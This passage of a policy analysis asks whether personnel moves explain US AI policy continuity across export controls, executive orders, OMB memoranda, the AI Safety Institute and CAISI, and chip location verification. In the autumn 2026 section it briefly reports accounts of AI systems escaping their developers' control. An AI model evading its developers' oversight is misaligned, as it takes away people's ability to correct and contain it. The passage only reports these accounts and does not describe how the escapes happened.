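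"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS adopted in 2023. That is about 2,400 Nvidia A100s, which score 4,992 each, or about 760 H100s, which score roughly 15,800 each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot get under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over linked sites. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

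The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also narrowed the ways chip factories and packaging companies can show that a chip is not restricted, which strengthened a rule Biden's officials had issued in their last week.

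The repeal got the most attention among trade lawyers, but nobody had been enforcing the rule it removed, while the parts that BIS kept or strengthened were in use. The five added countries had all been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, which was subject to quotas. Trump's version replaced quotas for most of the world with licences for the places where officials thought chips were being diverted. That is closer to Khan's 2021 advice than the quotas were. The data centre licences also cover large purchases of cloud computing, which Khan had proposed covering and the 2022 rule had left out.

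The rule is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It is already in force, although BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster warned that it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centre deals were legal, so it may face a challenge.

### Who wrote it

BIS announced that the Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule, apparently to distance itself from the text. By law the decision still belonged to Commerce, and the rule includes Lutnick's own finding that the five countries carry a higher risk of diversion.

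No public account names the drafters, so it is not known whether they included former officials or people from think tanks, which is the fact most needed to test the personnel hypothesis. The people known to have pushed for tighter controls were mostly cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed "for months". *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying "Commerce has the pen". Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, had overseen an intelligence memo on Megaspeed that Lutnick received in May 2026. Rubio had wanted stricter chip rules since his time in the Senate, before anyone briefed him for the job.

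None of the former CSET and NSCAI staff behind the 2022 controls was known to be in government, and Trump had fired Feith. Kessler is the only senior figure in this account who had left government and returned. He had served in another part of the Commerce Department in Trump's first term and worked on China cases as a lawyer in between. He championed the affiliates rule, but on Megaspeed he deferred to Lutnick, his secretary, whom he could not overrule. Other officials wanted Oracle to drop a $7 billion contract under which China's Tencent would lease its chips, and Kessler relayed Lutnick's objections, according to a New York Times report that Rogelberg cites. Cancelling the contract would have halted a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

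The two bodies credited with the text had also changed since Biden's time. The NSC's technology directorate was gone, and the Treasury had taken on a larger role in AI policy. The Wire China reported that BIS staff had already been left out of work on the May 2025 controls on chip design software. A few specialists at the Treasury and the NSC were evidently able to write a long, technical export rule, which weakens the claim that the knowledge had left with the BIS staff. Career officials not mentioned in the press release may have helped them.

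### Did the Nvidia affair prompt it?

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), also described the rule as influenced by the scandal, but called the rule "long-awaited". The law firm Wiley also called it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

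Officials are unlikely to have written 132 pages of technical regulation in a few days. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) also cites sources who said Trump had approved action on chip sales three times while Lutnick delayed it. If so, Trump had agreed before the resignation, and the obstacle was one cabinet secretary. The sources were probably Lutnick's rivals, however. Commerce flatly denied one of the confrontations the article described, and Bessent and Lutnick had been at odds since both sought the Treasury job in 2024. Bessent's "for months" also referred to blacklisting Megaspeed, not to the rule on remote access.

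The resignation probably explains the rule's date. It made Megaspeed a national story and exposed Lutnick to questions from senators of both parties, who have called him to testify on 10 December. Reuters reported that White House officials were considering whether to remove him. In that position, he could hardly keep blocking a rule that much of the cabinet wanted. Republicans had also just lost the midterm elections heavily, and a Democratic Congress would be more likely to investigate. The case fits Kingdon's theory well, since a proposal was ready and an event made it hard to refuse. The resignation cannot explain the rule's details, such as the threshold or the five countries.

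Trump said Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," he said on the day he left for a trip to Asia and a meeting with Xi. Trump let the rule go ahead anyway, during a trade truce.

### What else changed when the staff left

The core of the 2022 policy stayed in place after the officials who wrote it left. In November 2026 American companies still could not sell China the most advanced AI chips, and the restrictions on chipmaking equipment and the foreign direct product rule remained in force. But the Trump administration had loosened the controls by allowing H20 sales for a fee, reviewing H200 licences case by case and suspending the affiliates rule, and the blacklist had stopped growing. The aim had also shifted. Biden's officials had always insisted that the controls were for national security and not a bargaining tool. In May 2025 Trump's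 administration restricted chip design software to retaliate for China's limits on rare earths, then lifted the restriction in July when Beijing agreed to resume some rare earth sales.

Several explanations that do not depend on the original staff could equally well explain why the core of the export controls survived. Regulations stay in force until someone removes them, and a president who wants to trade controls for concessions needs controls to trade. Members of both parties in Congress also wanted the controls kept.

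Feith's departure fits the growth of the exceptions in time. With his directorate in place, the administration planned tougher controls and banned the H20. Three months after he left, it reversed the ban. A former official who spoke to The Wire China compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". But four other things changed in the same spring and summer:

- Trade talks with China gave the White House a reason to hold back or give way on chips.
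- Huang began to make his case directly to Trump. When Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in August, two analysts heard Nvidia's own talking points.
- David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, campaigned against the Diffusion Rule and wrote in May that it "MUST GO". Commerce abandoned it five days later.
- Trump made decisions himself, including the 15 per cent deal, in which technical staff had little part.

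Any of these could have produced the reversal even if Feith had stayed. The H20 decision is particularly weak evidence that his departure mattered, because the president personally negotiated its terms. For Feith to change the outcome, the president would have had to take advice he was inclined to reject.

The rule of November 2026 tightened the controls, and this second comparison is less favourable to the personnel hypothesis. The NSC directorate was still closed, and the veterans who had left BIS had not returned, as far as anyone has reported. Of the four rival pressures, two were unchanged, since Trump was still president and the truce with China was still in force. The other two had weakened, because Sacks had moved to an outside advisory council earlier in the year and Huang had resigned. This suggests that the access of Nvidia and its allies influenced the exceptions more than the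 number of export control specialists in government did, though there are too few cases to be sure.

Losing the specialists probably did more damage to the quality of the work. The administration made policy through a press release, a revenue deal that it never wrote into law and a letter to a single company. Commerce drafted a replacement for the Diffusion Rule and then withdrew it, and for eighteen months exporters had to guess which parts of the old rule still applied. Kessler's main initiative lasted about six weeks. An experienced team might have avoided some of this, but Biden's team was experienced too, and the head of its own agency did not much like the Diffusion Rule it wrote.

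## AI executive orders and government AI offices, 2016 to 2026

Most of the chip controls are regulations, which stayed in place after their authors left. Executive orders, budget office memoranda and small offices have less legal protection, so their survival should depend more on the people who work on them. But at each of the last three changes of president, the new officials kept some AI policies they had not helped write, even in 2025, after Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order.

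### Obama's reports and Trump's first order

In October 2016 Obama's science office published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which made 23 recommendations, and a research plan that set seven priorities for federal AI spending. In December the White House added a report on the jobs that AI might eliminate. None of these documents was binding, so Trump had nothing to revoke when he took office a month later. His officials ignored the report on jobs. In March 2017 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told an interviewer that job losses from AI were "not even on our radar screen".

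Trump's officials reissued the research plan in 2019 with the same seven priorities and added an eighth, on partnerships with companies. Biden's officials reissued it in 2023 and added a ninth, on international cooperation.

Lynne Parker, a computer scientist from the University of Tennessee, helped lead work on the 2016 plan while at the National Science Foundation. She joined OSTP in 2018, in time for the plan's first revision. Trump's White House then made her the first director of the National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had created, and she kept that job under Biden until August 2022. In 2025 she returned to OSTP as principal deputy director.

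Parker is probably the best example in AI policy of one person working on the same document as presidents changed, and she did so from a university and a science agency, not a think tank. But Biden's version came out nine months after she left. The plan's priorities were also broad, such as long-term research, shared data and a trained workforce, and the research agencies had a strong incentive to keep a plan that justified their budgets.

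Michael Kratsios came to OSTP from Thiel Capital in 2017 and helped lead the work on the February 2019 order, the first executive order on AI. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), the transcript of a public interview, he recalled that most Washington think tanks then had nobody writing about AI. If he is right, the 2019 order owed little to them. In the order, Trump told research agencies to make AI a priority, open government data to researchers and prepare technical standards. Kratsios described its main aim as leadership in research, which Trump inherited from Obama's plan and put into a stronger legal form.

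### Trump's orders under Biden

Biden kept the 2019 order and a second AI order from December 2020. The second order set principles for agencies' own use of AI and required each agency to publish a yearly list of its AI systems. Kratsios left for the data company Scale AI, and Biden's officials took over the lists.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that 15 of the 20 agency lists of AI uses it examined had gaps or errors. Congress had already required the lists by statute in December 2022, so they no longer depended on a president's order.

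Biden also built on Trump's 2020 order, which had told each agency to name an official responsible for applying the principles. In 2023 Biden turned that role into a chief AI officer with wider duties. Nobody who had written the 2020 order needed to be in office for this to happen. The order was uncontroversial and gave agencies a structure that Biden's staff could use, and most executive orders of that kind survive a change of president.

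### What survived the revocation of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. Three days later he signed a replacement that gave Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan. Kratsios said at CSIS that "fear" had driven almost all of Biden's AI decisions. He also said Trump's team had argued during the transition about whether to write another national strategy, and had settled on a list of actions instead.

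The requirement for developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government ended at once, and BIS never finished the regulation it had proposed for collecting those reports. RAND's staff had been more involved in this part of the order than in any other. Other offices and programmes continued because officials chose not to end them, including the chief AI officers, the AI Safety Institute and a pilot programme that gives academic researchers access to computing power. Trump's own plan later endorsed the pilot programme.

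Six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order directing the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land for AI data centres. Trump left it in force for six months, and in April 2025 his Energy Department listed 16 possible sites. In July he revoked it with an order that also opened federal land to data centres and sped up their permits. The policy of putting data centres on federal land survived, though none of Biden's AI advisers was in government to defend it. Technology companies wanted the land and the electricity under both presidents.

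### The budget office's rules before and after 2025

Trump's January 2025 order required the budget office to revise Biden's guidance on agencies' use of AI within 60 days. Few people in AI policy fit the personnel hypothesis better than Russell Vought, who ran the office. He had directed it at the end of Trump's first term, founded the think tank Center for Renewing America after the 2020 election, and returned in 2025 with detailed plans for remaking the government. The memorandum he signed on 3 April 2025 differed from Biden's much less than his background would have suggested.

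| Subject | March 2024 memorandum (Biden) | April 2025 memorandum (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer in each agency | Required | Kept |
| AI governance board in larger agencies | Required | Kept |
| Yearly public list of AI uses | Required | Kept |
| Public AI strategy from larger agencies | Within 365 days | Within 180 days |
| Uses that need extra safeguards | Two groups, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | One group, "high-impact" |
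| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight of those uses | By 1 December 2024 | By April 2026 |
| Appeal against an AI-assisted decision | Required for rights-impacting uses | Kept for high-impact uses |
| Specific checks for discrimination | Required for rights-impacting uses | Dropped |
| Option to have a human decide instead | Required where practicable | Dropped |

The later memorandum kept some of the earlier one's wording as well as its structure. Both cover cases in which an AI system's output is the "principal basis" for a decision with legal, material or binding effects. Both also require an agency that cannot meet the minimum safeguards to stop using the system unless it gets a waiver.

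Laws required the guidance and the yearly lists, which explains part of this continuity. But Vought also kept the chief AI officers and governance boards, which no statute required. Although the AI in Government Act of 2020 calls for guidance on discriminatory effects, the new memorandum covers civil rights only in general terms.

Career staff may have drafted both versions, which would explain the shared phrases, although the office has not named the drafters. The new officials also had their own reason to keep the existing structure, since they needed someone in each agency to push the faster adoption of AI that Trump wanted. The effect of Vought's return is clearest in the clauses on discrimination, where the two presidents openly disagreed.

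### The AI Action Plan after its drafter left

Kratsios, as head of OSTP, was responsible for the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and Dean Ball wrote most of it. Ball told Statecraft that he "held the pen". He said this mattered because every agency sends comments on a draft, many of the comments conflict, and the person who keeps the document decides between them.

The office had also asked the public for ideas and received about 10,000 responses, from AI companies, banks, civil society groups and Hollywood actors. Kratsios presented the number as a sign of wide interest. With so many responses, a drafter could also find plenty of support for whichever proposals he already preferred.

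The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and exports. Kratsios traced the export part to his first term in government, when he travelled the world asking other governments to remove Huawei telecoms equipment. They often refused, he said, because the United States could not offer a complete alternative with financing. After four years of thinking about this, he wanted American companies to sell chips, cloud services, models and applications as one package, and he wanted the Export-Import Bank and another federal lender to help pay for it.

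This case supports the personnel hypothesis more directly than any other in these orders, because Kratsios describes carrying an idea from one government job to a later one. But the account is his own, and he gave it a week after the plan came out. American chip and cloud companies wanted more exports regardless of who ran OSTP, and Sacks had also been campaigning for them. Kratsios's experience explains the details, such as the packages and the role of the development lenders, better than it explains the decision to promote exports.

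Ball left in August 2025, after about four months, and went to the Foundation for American Innovation. A year later he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI and still a fellow at the think tank, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project. The table tracks eight of the more than 90 recommendations he left behind.

| Recommendation | What happened after Ball left |
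|---|---|
| Ask the public which federal rules hold AI back | OSTP did so in September 2025 |
| Evaluate Chinese AI models | CAISI published a study of DeepSeek in September 2025, but had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026 |
| Buy only AI models free of ideological bias | The budget office issued guidance in December 2025 |
| Offer complete AI packages for export | The Commerce Department began setting up a programme in October 2025 |
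| Use AI to speed up science | Trump signed an order on this in November 2025 |
| Discourage burdensome state AI laws | Trump signed an order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge them |
| Test the most advanced models for security risks | Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 |
| Enforce the chip controls more strictly | BIS lost staff and loosened some controls, then issued the rule of November 2026 |

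Progress was fastest where there was a deadline. Trump signed orders on exports and ideological bias the same day the plan came out, with deadlines of 90 and 120 days. The Commerce Department roughly met its deadline, and the budget office was three weeks late. This supports Ball's observation that agencies carry out provisions that have deadlines.

The plan evidently continued after he left. This was an easy test of continuity, because Kratsios was still at OSTP, the president was the same, and agencies had a published text to work from. But it suggests that a drafter becomes replaceable once the draft is public and someone senior still wants it. The June 2026 scheme is a doubtful example of continuity, because Trump's officials had a more urgent reason for it than a year-old recommendation.

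### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal standards agency, to carry out part of the 2023 order. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was a White House economic adviser who had helped to write the order, according to Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*. The Commerce Department appointed her in February 2024. She negotiated agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test their models before release. She left on 5 February 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

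For a few weeks the institute seemed unlikely to survive. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had also left, so neither body had a permanent leader (Fortune, 2025). Trump's officials excluded the institute's staff from the delegation to an international AI summit in Paris. On 19 February Axios reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, which would leave the institute "gutted". Career status gave the institute's staff little protection, because it was barely a year old and new federal employees can be dismissed easily during their probation.

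The office survived anyway, and on 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and remained industry's main point of contact for testing. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists the new priorities as cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, most of which are national security matters. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the change as the "core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

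He was largely right about the testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traced CAISI's pre-release evaluations to the process the Biden administration had set up. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October 2026. Twenty months after Kelly left, her agreements had grown into a larger programme under officials who disliked the order that had created her job.

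CAISI's leadership was much less stable than its work. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him while he was still in the hiring process. An official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to the Washington Post, as reported by MeriTalk, he had to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. In both accounts he lasted only days. If the Post is right, his connection to Anthropic outweighed his technical knowledge, which fits the loyalty test that Ball described.

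Chris Fall replaced him. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. His move from government to MITRE and back fits the personnel hypothesis, but he resigned on 20 July 2026, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST and a former engineering dean at Purdue University, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

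The office also lost some of its independence and communicated far less with the public. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited two former officials who said that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. CAISI had stopped publishing its safety evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A year earlier, by contrast, Ball had said that the White House mostly left departments to write their own rules.

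CAISI was renamed again after Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in September 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change mostly concerned labels. The State Department's instructions extended the new term to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records alone (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). By then the center had gone through two earlier names, every permanent director had left, and no statute guaranteed its existence. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has called for making it a permanent unit of NIST by law.

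### The British institute

Britain set up the first government body of this kind in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government turned a small taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it after winning the July 2024 election, and it was still operating under Andy Burnham in 2026. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, while the Associated Press puts its British counterpart's at roughly $80 million.

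A new British prime minister brings in new ministers and a few political advisers, while civil servants stay. Most of the institute's staff are civil servants, including researchers it hired from AI companies and universities. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor Sunak had appointed as chair, remained under Starmer. Jade Leung had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and worked at OpenAI before joining the British government in 2023. She became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, also Starmer's adviser on AI. In Washington, Burns lost his job within days of getting it, possibly because his background was similar to Leung's.

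Both main British parties wanted the institute from the start, so no hostile government has tested whether its permanent staff could keep it open. Ministers could have closed it without a vote, because Parliament had not written it into law by the end of 2025. Most of CAISI's staff were not political appointees either, and American turnover was mainly among directors.

In February 2025, Keir Starmer's government renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. No election or change of minister had prompted this. Four months later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar change for similar reasons, renaming the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since Britain narrowed its institute's focus without new leaders, the arrival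 of new people in 2025 is a less convincing explanation for CAISI's new aim. The two cases are not fully independent, though, because Britain acted less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration and may have been adjusting to Washington.

### The turnover of 2026

By June 2026 two of the main architects of Trump's AI policy were stepping back. David Sacks had moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside panel, and Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing their work, including the effort to override state AI laws. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, was also about to leave. Influence passed to Lutnick, to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and to Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, who had not usually dealt with AI day to day.

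Policy changed in the same months. On 2 June Trump signed the order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government review. The law firm Taft noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that his earlier orders had mostly concerned deregulation and state laws. If Sacks and Krishnan had been holding back government oversight, their departure would explain the change.

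The dates weaken that explanation. In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. The newsletter Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the order to that announcement. Officials had a version ready for Trump to sign on 21 May, while Krishnan was still in the White House. Trump pulled out because he thought it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and he signed a similar text twelve days later. The president had changed his mind, while the staff were mostly the same on both dates.

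The people around Trump still influenced how the scheme worked. Officials considered a 90-day review period but settled on 30 days, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Curi reported that Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worried that it would slow development or reduce competition. So Sacks still had a say after moving to the outside panel. The scheme's voluntary form looks like a compromise between the two camps, but there is not enough public evidence to confirm that. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many of the scheme's details were confidential. The White House later declined to hand over key documents that a non-profit had sued for, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

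In the autumn, events again came first, then policy, then appointments. Reports spread that AI systems were escaping their developers' control. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies and asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members. In *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, Gold (2026), who covers technology for Semafor, had already described the promised AI adviser as an attempt to smooth over bad publicity.

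Clayton had also served in Trump's first term, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. That job did not involve AI, so he brought no earlier AI policy back with him, but his background may still affect what the group recommends. His co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi that rigid legislation would soon be obsolete. Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits, reported directly to company boards, could restrain AI companies because securities law attaches serious consequences to such audits. Clayton would find that idea familiar from his time at the SEC. But Kupor is a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where Krishnan also worked, and investors have their own reasons to prefer audits to licences.

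Trump's decision to appoint an AI "czar", a White House adviser who oversees an issue across departments, also went against how his own officials had wanted to run the White House. Ball's interviewer at Statecraft recalled that Vought opposed czars because they overlap with cabinet secretaries. By October 2026 the departments were taking conflicting approaches to AI, and Trump appointed a czar despite that objection.

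In December The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described the effect of further staff upheavals. Wiles, no longer chief of staff, had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" since about April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and had directed the work of the departments. An emergency had drawn her into AI policy, and coordination then depended so heavily on her that her departure left a gap.

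Staff changes in 2026 therefore seem to have affected how well the government worked more than which direction it took. The evidence is thin, because it covers only eight months and comes mostly from anonymous officials, some of them rivals. Clayton's group has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027. Wiles, who had pressed for some oversight, will not be chief of staff when the report arrives. If the reviews of new models lapse over the winter although the dangers that prompted them have not eased, her absence would be a plausible reason.

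## Influence of published analysis without staff moves

Some proposals seem to become policy even though their authors never enter government. But it is hard to prove that officials took an idea from a particular paper, and political scientists have only indirect ways of checking.

### Counting, asking and comparing texts

The simplest way to measure a think tank's influence is to count how often it appears in the press or testifies before Congress. The political scientist Donald Abelson did this for American and Canadian think tanks in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002) but warned against treating visibility as influence. Newspapers may quote a think tank daily about a tax bill that party leaders settled without its input, and a think tank that briefs officials in private may never appear in print.

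Surveys come closer to measuring influence, because they ask the people think tanks are trying to reach. For his 2004 book contrasting Brookings with Heritage, Andrew Rich surveyed congressional staff and journalists and followed several pieces of legislation. He concluded that research matters most while politicians are still deciding which options to consider. Think tanks nevertheless put much of their effort into commentary on bills that are nearly finished, when research mostly gives each side arguments for a position it already holds.

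*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more recent survey in which 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. This is believable, but it concerns what officials like to read, and an official who values good data can still write the rule that the head of the agency wants.

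Citations in official documents leave a better record, but they can also mislead. According to the same paper, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they are rejecting, because a rule is easier to defend in court if the agency has shown that it considered the objections. So at most about a third of these citations accompany a change, and some of those changes would have happened anyway.

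Researchers can also compare the wording of a report with that of a law. This comparison misses ideas that a drafter has reworded, and it cannot show who copied whom. Cruz found all six of Alstott's Senate recommendations in Biden's 2023 order, but Alstott may have known what was in the draft.

The most relevant citation study for policy continuity, by Alexander Furnas and colleagues (2025), examined which scientific papers congressional committees and think tanks cite. Tran and colleagues report that only 5 per cent of the cited papers were cited by both political sides. For published research to carry policies from one party's government to the next, the two parties would presumably have to read more of the same research. The study covers scientific papers and Congress, though, and officials can use a think tank report without citing it.

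E.J. Fagan's *The Thinkers* (2024) links the growth of partisan think tanks, such as Heritage and the Center for American Progress, to party polarization. If he is right, a partisan think tank may sustain its own party's support for a policy while giving the other party more reason to cancel it. The chip controls seem to be an exception, since Republicans in Congress have cited much the same arguments about China's supply chain as Biden's officials did.

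### Evidence in public comments

A think tank can also send its analysis directly to an agency as a written comment on a proposed regulation. Agencies ask for comments on subjects where they have not yet proposed a rule, too.

Tran and colleagues collected comments on AI from 40 such requests by ten federal agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and discarded 10,452 that were under two pages long, about 80 per cent of which came from individuals. Removing form letters and unreadable files left 2,664. They used language models to extract every source the comments cited, checked samples by hand, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

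Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society organisations, which presumably include most think tanks, cited 2.3 times as many. For research articles, universities cited about eight times as many as businesses, and civil society organisations more than three times as many. Companies mostly cited websites. At least for written comments, this counts against a common fear that companies win on AI regulation by overwhelming officials with technical material. Companies also have other ways to reach officials, such as lobbying.

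Over half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 organisations, including thirteen civil society organisations and nine universities, made 55 per cent of these self-citations. Published analysis often reaches an agency because the people who wrote it sent it there. A study that counted only job moves would overlook these people, who stayed outside government.

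The study can't show whether any of this changed a rule, because many of the 40 requests have not led to a regulation. Earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies respond to comments, and disproportionately to those from businesses, but studies that compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found weak links or none.

BIS can put chip controls into force before taking public comments, and it does so for most of them. An analyst who wants to change such a rule before it takes effect needs another way to reach the people drafting it, such as a private briefing or a government job. This is a reason to expect staff to matter more for chip controls than for ordinary regulations, where outsiders can formally submit a paper to the drafters.

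### How chip location verification works

The best current example of an idea moving from think tanks into a bill is location verification for AI chips. Smugglers usually tell the exporter that the chips are going to a permitted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then ship them on to China. An exporter who could check a chip's location would notice the diversion.

In the main technical proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres. A chip in Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away and could not answer in less than 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the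 reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The method works only if the chip signs its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy, because otherwise another computer near Singapore could answer for it.

Think tanks published versions of this idea before Congress took it up. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Secure, Governable Chips*, on security features built into the hardware. Later that year, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a smaller Washington think tank, published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which described the timing method in detail.

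### From proposal to the Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. On 15 May he and seven other members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Republican Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version. His office's press release said the bill would require location verification on export-controlled chips and tell the Commerce and Defense departments to study further security features.

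The order of events is consistent with Congress adopting a think tank's idea, but there are at least two other possible sources. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, and he described himself to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats as "Congress' chip designer". He could have worked out the timing method himself. The bill could also have come from the work of the committee, which investigates China. Its press release, quoted by Asianet Newsable, presented the bill as a response to the committee's report concluding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips.

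Neither Foster nor the House bill's lead sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, came to Congress from a think tank. The drafters are harder to identify, because a bill lists its sponsors but not the aides who worked on it or the lawyers in Congress's drafting offices who put it into legal language. Some of those aides may have come from think tanks or fellowships.

Some wording in the later drafts resembles the research. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text from July, mentions "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server". But researchers who study how to locate computers from response times have long called their reference machines landmarks, so the drafter could just as easily have taken the word from them as from a think tank.

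The same draft shows how the idea weakened on its way through Congress. Timing the chip's reply had become one option in a list that also included on-site audits and American companies certifying that all their chips were accounted for. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who has no legal training but quotes the text at length, notes that the March 2026 version lets Commerce decide which option to require. The deadlines had also grown longer since May 2025, which Rehman attributes to industry pressure.

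Foster also lost half of what he first proposed. His plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up isn't part of the bill as its supporters describe it, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, complains that opponents wrongly accuse the bill of requiring "kill switches". Foster is a sponsor, an expert and a sitting member of Congress, so being on the inside evidently doesn't guarantee that an author's design is adopted.

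Think tanks and their allies were more visible in the campaign for the bill than in its origins. FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed it the day before a committee vote. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also endorsed it, citing an estimate that smugglers had diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. That was the middle estimate in a June 2025 CNAS report, but the endorsement left out the report's range, which started at 10,000. GeoComply, which sells location-checking software and stands to gain from the bill, linked to the same report in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. The CNAS report came out a month after Foster and his colleagues introduced the bill, so it can't have inspired the bill, but it gave supporters an estimate to cite.

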